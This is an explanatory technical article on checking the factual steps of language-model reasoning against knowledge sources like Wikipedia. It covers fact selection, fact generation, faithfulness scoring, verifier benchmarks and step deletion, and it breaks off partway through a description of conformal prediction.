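# Checking chain-of-thought steps against external knowledge: fact selection and fact generation

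## Chains of thought, their factual errors and two ways to correct them

Fact selection and fact generation are two methods for correcting false statements in a language model's written reasoning. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. It usually does better on hard questions if it first writes out some reasoning. This reasoning includes claims about the world, such as a date, the population of a town or the name of a hit song, and some of them are false. Both methods compare the claims with an outside knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and rebuild the reasoning from statements that agree with it. He, Zhang and Roth introduced the two terms in *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023). Their experiments used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so their numbers are out of date, but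 the procedure applies to any model whose reasoning one can read.

### Chains, votes and outside evidence

A chain of thought is the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) obtained such chains by putting a few solved problems into the prompt, each with its working spelled out, so that the model imitated the format on a new problem. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Reasoning models, the kind now in general use, need no such examples because their developers train them to reason at length before they answer. The reasoning they write in their thinking block is called a trace.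 A step is one sentence, or one atomic claim, in a chain or trace.

The same model can write different chains for the same question because it picks each next piece of text partly at random. Drawing several chains this way is called sampling. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes self-consistency, a method that samples several chains and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The idea is that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistaken reasoning leads to different ones. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. The gain on StrategyQA may be smaller partly because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so mistaken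 chains all agree, though accuracy there also started higher. Self-consistency doesn't check facts, so if the same false date appears in most of the samples, it can lead the method to choose a wrong answer.

Checking the facts takes two more tools, retrieval and an entailment model. Retrieval searches a text collection for passages relevant to a query. A common method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An entailment model then scores whether a passage implies or contradicts a statement. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) point out in *FEVER* that standard entailment tasks supply the passage, whereas a system that verifies claims has to find it first. A check can therefore fail because the search returns the wrong passage or because the entailment model misjudges the right one.

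### Wrong facts and wrong inferences

He et al. divide a chain of thought into supporting facts, the inferences that link them, and a final answer. In their example, GPT-3 is asked whether Albany, Georgia, will reach 100,000 inhabitants before Albany, New York. It wrote that Albany, New York, has about 98,000 people and Albany, Georgia, about 77,000 (supporting facts), that Albany, New York, is therefore more populous (an inference), and that the answer is no. The step to the final answer assumes that the more populous town will reach 100,000 first, but He et al. still rate the output highly.

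Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) drew much the same distinction on a larger scale in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Their annotators marked each step in 1,002 chains from three older models as a fact to verify against a source, an inference from earlier steps, or both. Only 200 chains counted as correct throughout. This standard is strict, because a chain also failed if the annotators found no supporting paragraph for one of its facts.

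GPT-3 made errors both in the facts it stated and in the conclusions it drew from them, and He and colleagues give an example of each. The first question is whether Lil Jon's top-ranked Billboard song was a collaboration with a member of The Lox, a rap trio. GPT-3 wrote that the song was "Get Low", with the East Side Boyz, but it was "Yeah", with Usher and Ludacris. Nobody from The Lox sang on either song, so GPT-3 reached the correct answer, no, from a false fact. The second question is whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. GPT-3 correctly gave the mountain's height as 3,776 metres and the sea's depth as about 3,741 metres, but then concluded that the summit would stay under water.

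Comparing steps with a knowledge source addresses only errors like the one about Lil Jon. A checker would approve both numbers in the Mount Fuji chain and leave the wrong answer uncorrected. Jacovi and colleagues describe the reverse case, a chain in which Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so Texas has more. The inference is valid, but the figure for Texas is wrong, so the figure has to be corrected and the conclusion drawn again. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, separates unsupported premises from invalid inferences because correcting a premise requires going back to the source, while correcting an inference requires redoing the reasoning.

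The problem persists in newer models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three models that were then at the frontier. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a false step, which could be a mathematical or physical error as well as a wrong fact. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps are true.

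How much a false step harms the answer seems to depend on the task. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analysed reasoning-model traces on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and found that most errors play no part in deriving the final answer, often because the model abandons the path that contained them. On short factual questions, however, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that traces with a false fact were substantially more likely to end in a false answer. They had a model with web search verify every intermediate fact in the traces of Gemini-2.5-Flash. Yu and colleagues caution that the false facts were not inserted deliberately, so the difficulty of the question may account for both errors.

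### The Aristotle example

He and colleagues explain their methods with the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which comes from StrategyQA. They imagine three sampled chains:

| Chain | Aristotle died in | First laptop invented in | Inference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2000 | 1980 | He used a laptop | Yes |
| R2 | 322 BC | 2000 | He did not use a laptop | No |
| R3 | 322 BC | 1980 | He did not use a laptop | No |

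A search of Wikipedia ideally returns two paragraphs. K1 gives Aristotle's dates as 384–322 BC, and K2 identifies the Epson HX-20 as the first laptop computer, invented in 1980. According to these paragraphs, R1 has the wrong death date, R2 has the wrong date for the laptop, and R3 has both dates right. R2's mistake doesn't affect its answer, because twenty years make no difference across a gap of more than two millennia. R1 also makes a weak inference, since a man who died in 2000 could have used a laptop but need not have. A plain majority vote would already answer no here, so the example is more informative when some of the chains are missing.

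Fact selection keeps only those of the model's statements that the knowledge source supports. Suppose that only R1 and R2 are available. K1 supports the death date in R2, and K2 supports the laptop date in R1, so selection takes one sentence from each chain. The result is the two facts in R3, which neither chain contained together. This works only because the model got each fact right at least once.

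Fact generation asks a question about a step and uses the knowledge source to write a new statement that answers it. Suppose only R1 is available. K2 supports its laptop date, but no paragraph supports its claim that Aristotle died in 2000. The method turns the faulty sentence into a verifying question, "When did Aristotle die?", looks for the answer in K1, and replaces the sentence with "Aristotle died in 322 BC." Generation can supply a fact that the model never produced, provided that the question asks about the faulty part of the sentence and the source contains the answer. Like selection, it ends with a list of supporting facts, from which a model must still infer yes or no.

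### Supported, contradicted, unknown

Checking a step gives one of three verdicts: supported if the source backs the step, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unknown if the evidence found doesn't settle it. K1 contradicts the death date in R1. If the search had missed K1, the verdict on the same sentence would have been unknown, and fact generation would have had nothing to replace the sentence with.

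Unknown should be kept separate from false, partly because every source has gaps. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced StrategyQA, gives the example of whether Justin Bieber owns a Zune, a music player. Wikipedia is unlikely to settle that, and the missing answer isn't evidence either way. Searches also miss information that is in the source. When Thorne and colleagues compared their annotators with experts who had no time limit and could search all of Wikipedia, the annotators had recorded only about 72% of the relevant sentences.

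Even a passage on the right subject may not settle whether a claim is true. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim that Shakira is Canadian, checked against a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. Their guidelines called for the label "not enough information", because the sentence does not rule out that she holds both citizenships, though most readers would call the claim refuted.

Whether an unsupported claim counts as an error also depends on the task, as Yu and colleagues note. If an answer must rest on a particular document, a claim that the document doesn't support is an error even if it is true. In an open search for facts, a lack of support doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A correction method that deletes every unsupported step will therefore delete some true ones.

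### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers on this subject use "faithfulness" in two senses. Source faithfulness means that the steps agree with the knowledge source, and process faithfulness means that the written reasoning agrees with what actually determined the model's answer. Chain R3 has complete source faithfulness with respect to K1 and K2, but comparing it with Wikipedia cannot show whether it has process faithfulness. The two dates may have led the model to answer no, or it might have answered no to any question that pairs an ancient philosopher with a modern machine. In 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain suggests how a model might have reached its answer, and they left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question.

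He and colleagues mean source faithfulness, although their subtitle, "Faithful Large Language Model Inference", could suggest otherwise. The faithfulness score they give a chain measures how well the retrieved evidence supports its steps. A step can be faithful to its source and still be false, since the source can be wrong or out of date.

### The test sets

Research on these methods repeatedly uses five test sets. StrategyQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue contain multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts to answer. FEVER contains claims to verify.

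- StrategyQA has 2,780 yes/no questions that leave the necessary steps unstated. He and colleagues tested on a random sample of 229, so one question more or less moves their accuracy by 0.44 percentage points.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs, marking the sentences that the answer depends on. To say when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, one must first identify him as Thom Yorke.
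- 2WikiMultihopQA, by Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions built by template from Wikipedia and from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as subject, relation and object. One asks for the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln.
- MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, such as which currency people use where Billy Giles died (Belfast, hence Northern Ireland, hence the pound). Its makers filtered out questions that a model could answer by skipping a hop, a shortcut that many HotpotQA questions allow.
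- FEVER has 185,445 claims, which annotators drew from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and then labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. It tests the verifier, the model or procedure that judges a statement, without any chain of thought around it.

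## How one step is scored against a knowledge source

To decide whether to keep or replace a statement, a method needs to measure how well the knowledge source supports it. He and colleagues compute this measure for each sentence of a chain. For "Aristotle died in 2000", from chain R1, BM25 first retrieves the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that best match the sentence. MPNet, a model that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, is then used to select the paragraph closest in meaning to the sentence. An entailment model compares the sentence with that paragraph and produces an entailment score and a contradiction score, each between 0 and 1. If both scores are low, the paragraph neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts the sentence.

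Only the most similar of the ten paragraphs reaches the entailment model, and it isn't always the most useful one. A paragraph about Aristotle's teaching in Athens might score higher on similarity than K1, the paragraph with his dates, and then the entailment model's input would contain nothing that contradicts the false death date.

The knowledge source can also be a database or a table. For questions about time, such as who was governor of Oregon when the film *Shanghai Noon* came out, He and colleagues looked up each sentence's names in Wikidata and used templates to turn the dates they found into sentences. For statements about a table, they used the table and word relations, such as the one between "married" and "spouse", from the databases WordNet and ConceptNet.

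### Three faithfulness functions

A faithfulness function combines the scores of a chain's factual sentences into one number for the whole chain. "Faithfulness" here means source faithfulness. Write M for a sentence's similarity to its paragraph, E for its entailment score and C for its contradiction score. He and colleagues used three functions, each of which adds up a contribution from every factual sentence:

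| Function | Contribution of one sentence | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M if M is above 0.5, otherwise E; then subtract C | StrategyQA with retrieved paragraphs; statements about tables |
| 2 | M + E | Questions about time |
| 3 | E if E is at least 0.6, otherwise 0; then subtract C if C is at least 0.99 | StrategyQA with its own evidence paragraphs |

Function 1 uses the entailment score only as a fallback. Once the similarity passes 0.5, a sentence is scored on how closely it resembles the paragraph, whether or not the paragraph implies it. For example, "Aristotle died in 2000" may well resemble a paragraph that gives his real dates. If its similarity were 0.8 and its contradiction score only 0.3, it would still add 0.5 to the chain's score. Function 1 therefore depends heavily on the entailment model to detect contradictions.

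Function 2 leaves out contradiction scores because the sentences built from Wikidata made them unreliable. It can add less to a step's score for a false date than for a true one, but it can't subtract anything for the false date.

He et al. used function 3 when they replaced the search with the evidence paragraphs that come with StrategyQA. They considered these paragraphs good enough to make the similarity score unnecessary. Of the three functions, function 3 comes closest to judging a sentence as supported, contradicted or unknown. An entailment score of 0.6 or more counts for the sentence, a contradiction score of 0.99 or more counts against it, and scores below these thresholds add nothing.

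The table below applies function 3 to the three Aristotle chains. The scores are assumed, to show the arithmetic.

| Chain | Death date | E | C | Adds | Laptop date | E | C | Adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 1980 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| R2 | 322 BC | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 2000 | 0.00 | 0.995 | −0.995 | −0.045 |
| R3 | 322 BC | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1980 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.85 |

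R3 scores highest, as it should, but R1 scores far higher than R2 even though each contains one false date and R1 also has the wrong answer. The entailment model gives R1's death date a contradiction score of 0.97, which function 3 ignores because it is below the threshold of 0.99. Had that score been 0.995, R1's total would have fallen by almost one point to −0.095, just below R2's.

Adding the contributions, instead of averaging them, favours chains with more supported sentences. If R1 also contained "Aristotle was a Greek philosopher", with an entailment score of 0.96, its total would rise to 1.86, ahead of R3, although it still has Aristotle dying in 2000. Averaging would put R3 ahead, with 0.925 against 0.62 for the longer R1. But a chain that stated only the death date would average 0.95 and beat R3, despite leaving out a fact that the answer needs. The effect may be small on StrategyQA,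 where most chains are a few sentences long, but it would matter more for the long traces of reasoning models.

### What the search contributes

He et al. tested whether searching with each reasoning step works better than searching with the original question. On StrategyQA, searching by step gave an accuracy of 77.73%. Searching by question gave 73.36%, the same as self-consistency without retrieval. The difference is ten of the 229 questions. On 169 questions about time, searching by step gave 39.05% and searching by question 36.69%, slightly below the 37.28% of self-consistency. Both samples are small, but searching by step was more accurate in each.

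This is likely because a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" contains no word about dying or inventing. BM25 matches words, so it has few useful words to match until a step mentions the fact that the answer depends on. A false step can still lead the search to the wrong paragraphs. Searching for "Lil Jon's top-ranked Billboard song was 'Get Low'" will tend to return paragraphs about "Get Low", which may not mention that "Yeah" ranked higher.

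The choice of search method made a much larger difference. He et al. replaced BM25 with DPR (dense passage retrieval), which compares learned numerical representations of the query and the paragraph instead of their words. Accuracy dropped from 77.73% to 58.52%, below the 65.94% for a single chain of thought with no checking. Using BM25 and DPR together gave 77.29%, which is one fewer correct answer than BM25 alone.

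Surprisingly, poor evidence does worse than no evidence, and He and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is function 1. If the paragraphs are off topic, sentences earn little credit but may still get contradiction scores, which could leave most chains with negative totals. The final vote adds the scores of all chains that give the same answer, so the more popular answer would lose because more negative scores are added to its total.

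An unsuitable knowledge source also lowered accuracy on the 1,200 statements about tables. Accuracy was 79.92% with WordNet and ConceptNet alone, compared with 84.00% for self-consistency. With the tables alone it was 84.75%, and adding the two databases to the tables led to one more statement being judged correctly.

### Smaller units: triples and atomic claims

A sentence can contain several facts, so a single score for it may not show which one is wrong. The model can instead write its facts in a form that is easier to look up. In *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) put examples in the prompt so that the model lists its evidence as triples of subject, relation and object before it explains its answer. When asked whether the sentence "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is plausible, one model in the paper mistook White, a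 basketball player, for a hockey player. Written as a triple, this mistaken claim is separate from the others and can be compared with a knowledge graph.

Each triple gets a factuality score. If the graph contains the triple, it counts as correct. If not, Wang and colleagues estimate its plausibility with TransR, which represents subjects, relations and objects as lists of numbers. It learns these numbers so that, in a true triple, the subject plus the relation is close to the object. The greater the distance, the less plausible the triple. This avoids automatically treating missing triples as false, though a plausible falsehood may also score well.

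Wang and colleagues also compute what they call a faithfulness score by joining the question, the triples and the answer into one text and measuring its similarity to the model's written explanation. They mean process faithfulness, but the score compares two texts that the same model wrote, so a high value shows only that the texts agree. It is little evidence of what determined the answer, and no evidence that the triples are true.

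The reliability of a response is half the average factuality of its triples plus half this similarity. Suppose R1, written as triples, gets a factuality of 0.2 for the death date and 1 for the laptop date, with a similarity of 0.9. Its reliability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. R3, with both triples correct and the same similarity, gets 0.95. Because factuality is an average, padding has less effect than in the functions of He and colleagues. However, 0.45 of R1's 0.75 comes from being consistent with itself. If a response's reliability is below a set threshold, the method adds correct triples from the graph to the prompt and has the model try again.

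Newer systems check ordinary prose from reasoning models, often against the open web. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split a trace into sentences and use a language model to discard those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". A fact-checking tool called Loki breaks each remaining sentence into atomic queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. In their example, a trace dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The web search is meant to catch the wrong date, while a separate check translates steps into formal logic and tests whether the subtraction follows from that date.

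If the evidence for a step is missing or conflicting, the system flags the step as a factual error. Chen and colleagues deliberately treat unknown claims the same as contradicted ones to miss fewer errors. They tested the system on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. Recall, the share of real errors that it flagged, was 0.801, compared with 0.658 for the better of two prompts given to GPT-5. Precision, the share of flags that were real errors, was 0.306, compared with 0.432, so about seven in ten of the system's flags were false alarms. These figures combine factual and logical errors, so they only partly reflect the performance of the web search.

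Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens to a flagged step. Chen and colleagues show the step and the evidence to a person, so a false alarm takes some of that person's time. A program that deleted or rewrote every flagged step without review would damage a lot of correct reasoning.

### How accurate verifiers are

Measuring a verifier requires steps that people have already judged. Jacovi and colleagues built REVEAL from the chains described earlier. They first rewrote each factual step so that it made sense on its own, replacing pronouns with names. They then retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs for each step, and five annotators judged whether a paragraph fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did none of these. This was hard even for people, and about 18% of the chains had at least one step on which no three annotators agreed. Jacovi and colleagues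 set these chains aside. Of the remaining factual steps, 43.8% had full support and 38.6% had none.

They then gave several verifiers both the step and the paragraph, so the verifiers didn't have to search for it. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses for each label and then averages over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Verifier (2024 test) | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or unknown | Valid inference or not |
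|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |

The T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained specifically for entailment, recognised support better than much larger general models. All three models did far worse when they also had to distinguish contradiction from a lack of evidence. Only 6% of the pairs were contradictions, and the T5 model produces a single entailment score, so it could not directly indicate a contradiction. Two of the faithfulness functions subtract a contradiction score, so a cautious threshold like 0.99 is easier to defend if entailment models are less reliable about contradiction than about support.

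Checking step by step also worked better than judging a whole chain at once. PaLM-2-L's macro-F1 was 61.9 when it gave one verdict on an entire chain and 76.4 when Jacovi and colleagues combined its verdicts on the separate steps. For GPT-3, the same change raised macro-F1 from 35.6 to 71.9.

Later systems are modestly better at recognising support. REVEAL is now one of eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 86.5 on REVEAL. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that, by November 2026, the six published systems with the highest overall averages on the benchmark scored between 88.6 and 91.6 on REVEAL.

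A verifier that scores around 90 still accepts many unsupported claims. GauntletScore, a commercial checker that consults up to three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree, scored 90.63 on REVEAL. It accepted 96.0% of the supported claims and rejected 85.3% of the unsupported ones. The test contains 400 supported claims and 1,310 unsupported ones, so it accepted about 384 supported claims and 193 unsupported ones. About a third of the claims it accepted therefore had no support in the paragraph. If the two groups were equal in size, the share would be about 13%. A verifier's approval is less reliable when more of the claims it checks are unsupported, and that proportion will vary with the model, the question and the quality of the search.

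Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Of the 100 REVEAL examples in their sample, 10 were ambiguous. After the data was cleaned, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine verifiers as larger models overtook it. Differences of a point or two between systems on REVEAL probably mean little.

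In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) set a harder test with newer models. They gave ten models questions and the passages needed to answer them, collected the reasoning, and kept 437 traces on which automatic judges disagreed. Human annotators then labelled all 2,044 steps in those traces. On the questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5.4 identified faulty steps with F1 scores of 80.5 and 82.5, and Gemini-3.1-Pro with 78.1 and 80.5. Half of the traces with a faulty step still reached the right answer.

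The instructions to a verifier can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, averaged 77.5 when told what kinds of error to look for and 68.8 when told only to judge whether each step was faithful. For steps based on evidence, there are four kinds of error: claims that no passage supports (46.2% of the errors), contradictions, facts attached to the wrong person or thing, and claims that information is missing when it is there.

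### Failures of search, splitting and judgement

A wrong verdict can come from the search, the verifier's judgement, or the way a system splits text into claims. Scores on REVEAL and GRACE measure only judgement, so a system that has to find its own evidence will usually do worse.

Jacovi and colleagues looked more closely at 40 steps for which they had found no support. Only 19 were false. For 6 of the 21 true steps, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. Another step contained two claims, and the evidence supported only one of them. One step referred to the basketball player Jaylen Brown only as "Brown". For the other 13, the paragraphs were relevant but left something out, such as what "ACM" stands for (the Association for Computing Machinery).

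How to classify those 13 is debatable. Jacovi and colleagues count most of them as retrieval failures, since a better search could have found the missing fact, and they estimate that imperfect retrieval explains about half of all unsupported steps. A verifier that could use its own background knowledge might have approved many of them without another search, but it would then rely on a model's memory, which the check was meant to avoid. Either way, deleting all 40 steps would have removed more true statements than false ones.

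In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) measured how missing evidence affects accuracy by removing one necessary passage from each question's context. They tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three multi-hop datasets, and the average accuracy of the answers was 44.9%. Accuracy rose to 85.8% when a verifier trained to notice missing evidence wrote a search query and the models were given the top three passages that BM25 found. The test used only 100 questions per dataset, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. It also shows that a separate verdict of "unknown" is useful in practice, since a verifier that reports missing evidence can start another search.

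Splitting text into claims also causes problems, because a sentence often loses its meaning when it stands alone. Seo and colleagues used a language model to screen statements from the 14 datasets without their context and discarded about 42% as unverifiable or ambiguous. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. Cutting sentences into smaller pieces may make this problem worse. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 identified verifiable claims with a balanced accuracy of 81.3 on whole sentences and 75.0 on atomic facts.

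Triples are even stricter. Kwon and colleagues tried to express the reasoning behind each question in the three datasets as a connected series of triples, all supported by the passages. They failed for about 3% of the questions in HotpotQA and up to 14% in MuSiQue. Some of these questions may have gaps in their evidence, and for others the model that extracted the triples may have missed a triple.

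Checking finer units catches errors that a single verdict on a longer text misses. On a set of news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21. Several of the additional errors GauntletScore caught were single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries. But on a set of claims drawn from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while the same component model accepted 88%. Hobbs and Hinson attribute this mostly to strictness, since their system rejected fair paraphrases and did not confirm claims when trivial details were missing.

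Judgement is weakest when a claim depends on several pieces of evidence. Seo and colleagues compared o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with MiniCheck, supplying the evidence to both. Over their whole cleaned collection, o1 had a macro-F1 of 88.7 and MiniCheck 81.2. The gap was wider on HOVER, a dataset of multi-hop claims, where o1 scored 85.3 and MiniCheck 74.9. Training seems to close part of this gap. When they added 25,200 artificial multi-hop examples to the training data of another small verifier, its score on HOVER rose from 75.6 to 81.0. Larger models have trouble with such claims too. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 65.02% on multi-hop claims from HOVER and a similar dataset.

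## Fact selection: keeping the statements that have support

Once the steps of several chains have scores, a method can use them to choose between whole chains or individual sentences. He and colleagues tried both, but they use the name "fact selection" only for choosing sentences. That method still starts by ranking whole chains.

### Choosing between whole chains

The basic method of He and colleagues is a vote in which better-supported chains count for more. They sampled nine chains for each StrategyQA question, because odd numbers had tended to work better for voting. They then added up the faithfulness scores of all the chains that gave the same answer and took the answer with the highest total:

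P̂ = arg max over P of Σᵢ 1(Pᵢ = P) · f(Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a sampled chain, Pᵢ is its answer and f(Rᵢ) is its faithfulness score. The factor 1(Pᵢ = P) equals 1 if the chain's answer is P and 0 otherwise, so each chain's score counts only toward its own answer. If every chain scored 1, the formula would count votes, as self-consistency does.

With the scores assumed for the Aristotle chains (0.90 for R1, −0.045 for R2 and 1.85 for R3), "yes" gets 0.90 and "no" gets −0.045 + 1.85 = 1.805, so "no" wins. R2 slightly lowers the total for "no" even though its answer is right.

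A simpler option is to skip the vote and take the answer of the best-supported chain. That is R3, so the answer is again "no". But the two methods can give different answers. If the model had produced R1 three times and R3 once, the vote would give "yes" 2.70 and "no" 1.85, while the best chain would still be R3. A common mistake can therefore win the weighted vote if the chains that contain it also contain enough true facts. Taking the best chain avoids this, but it relies on one chain's score, so a single error by the entailment model can decide the answer. On the 229 StrategyQA questions, the vote got seven more right than the best chain.

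Neither method helps if every chain contains a damaging error. Suppose only R1 and R2 are available. The vote gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" −0.045, and the best chain is R1. Both methods therefore output that Aristotle used a laptop, even though each chain has one date right.

### Choosing between sentences

Fact selection can combine the two. He and colleagues implemented it in four steps:

1. Take the chain with the highest faithfulness score as a template.
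2. Group the sentences of all the chains by topic, using their MPNet similarity.
3. Score each sentence separately with the faithfulness function.
4. Replace each fact in the template with the highest-scoring sentence from its group.

With only R1 and R2 available, R1 is the template. If the grouping works as intended, the two death dates form one group and the two laptop dates another:

| Topic | R1 | Score | R2 | Score | Kept |
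|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's death | 2000 | 0 | 322 BC | 0.95 | 322 BC |
| First laptop | 1980 | 0.90 | 2000 | −0.995 | 1980 |

A model derives a new answer from the selected facts, so the template's answer, "yes", isn't kept. R1 only determines which topics the facts cover.

This procedure replaces each fact in the template with the highest-scoring sentence in its group, even if that sentence has no support. It doesn't delete any facts. If the source contradicts one sentence in a group and neither supports nor contradicts another, the method keeps the second, because its score of 0 is higher than a negative score. It can therefore keep a vague or obscure claim. The method also can't add a topic that the template lacks, even if another chain has a well-supported fact about it.

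The grouping can go wrong too. In the question about the two Albanys, GPT-3 gave the population of each town in nearly identical sentences. If the algorithm put both sentences in one group, it would replace both with whichever had more support. The model would then have the same population figure twice and couldn't compare the two towns.

The right fact must appear in at least one chain but needn't appear in a majority, which is an advantage over voting. If the model states the right fact in 20% of its samples, the chance that at least one of nine chains contains it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If it does so in only 2% of samples, the chance falls to about 17%. If all nine chains wrongly name "Get Low" as Lil Jon's top-ranked song, selection can't recover the right one. Sampling more chains therefore helps with facts the model sometimes gets right, but not with facts it never gets right, and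 it adds more sentences to check.

In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-Based Retrofitting*, by Guan, Liu and colleagues, "fact selection" instead means picking the relevant triples from a knowledge graph before comparing a draft answer with them.

### Answering from verified steps only

A stricter approach deletes every step that fails the check without replacing it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They prompt a model to write its trace as a list of atomic claims, each with references to the passages that support it and, optionally, the model's confidence in it. A separate verifier labels each claim as entailed, contradicted, not in the context or unverifiable. Another component then derives the answer from only the verified claims.

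As a further test, Karim and colleagues blank out the passages that a claim cites and run the verifier on the claim again. If the verifier still approves the claim, its approval didn't depend on those passages and may have come from its own memory.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how far one probability is from another. For probabilities a and b, in bits, it is

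a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose the model states a claim with a confidence of 0.9, and the verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.1 with the cited passages blanked out and 0.6 with them restored. Raising the probability from 0.1 to the stated 0.9 would take 2.54 bits of evidence, but the passages provide only 1.08, so the test flags the claim. If the passages had raised the probability to 0.95, they would have provided 2.88 bits and the claim would have passed.

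On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, Karim and colleagues used a variant that required a fixed reliability of 0.75 and tried several ways of removing the evidence. About 21% of the traces from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, passed. Of these, 83.3% had the right answer, compared with 61.5% of the flagged traces. Evidence for the steps therefore predicts a correct answer. But the comparison is between whole traces, so it doesn't show whether deleting the bad steps from a flagged trace would correct its answer.

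### What a deleted step leaves behind

Deletion can cause trouble because later steps often build on earlier ones. Consider the MuSiQue question about which currency people use where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, so the answer is the pound. Suppose a model writes the following chain:

| Step | Verdict | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Billy Giles died in Dublin. | Contradicted | Deleted |
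| Dublin is in Ireland. | Supported | Kept |
| Ireland uses the euro. | Supported | Kept |

Both remaining statements are true and would get a perfect score for source faithfulness, but nothing connects them to Billy Giles any more. A careful model would respond that it can't answer from these facts, while a less careful one would answer "the euro", the only currency mentioned, and the deletion would have removed the evidence of its mistake.

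A correct chain can break in the same way. If the search fails to find a passage about Giles, the statement "Billy Giles died in Belfast" gets the verdict "unknown", and strict deletion removes it. The chain still says that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that Northern Ireland uses the pound. A model may well guess "the pound" from these statements, but the chain no longer gives a reason for that answer.

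Swapping sentences one at a time doesn't fully solve this. If another sample contains the correct chain, fact selection can replace Dublin with Belfast in the first step. But in the second step, "Dublin is in Ireland" and "Belfast is in Northern Ireland" are both true, so which one stays depends on small differences in their scores. Fact selection could then keep three supported statements that don't answer the question together: Giles died in Belfast, Dublin is in Ireland, and Ireland uses the euro.

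### Choosing the cut-off: conformal prediction

Any method that deletes steps needs a rule for how much support is enough. He and colleagues used fixed thresholds, such as 0.6 for entailment, which don't tell a user how many errors will get through. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that sets the threshold from labelled examples so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to the claims in a model's answers. The procedure is as follows:

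1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1, and collect a model's answers to n questions.
2. Split each answer into claims, score every claim, and have people label which claims are true.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. A threshold at or above this score removes all the errors in that answer.
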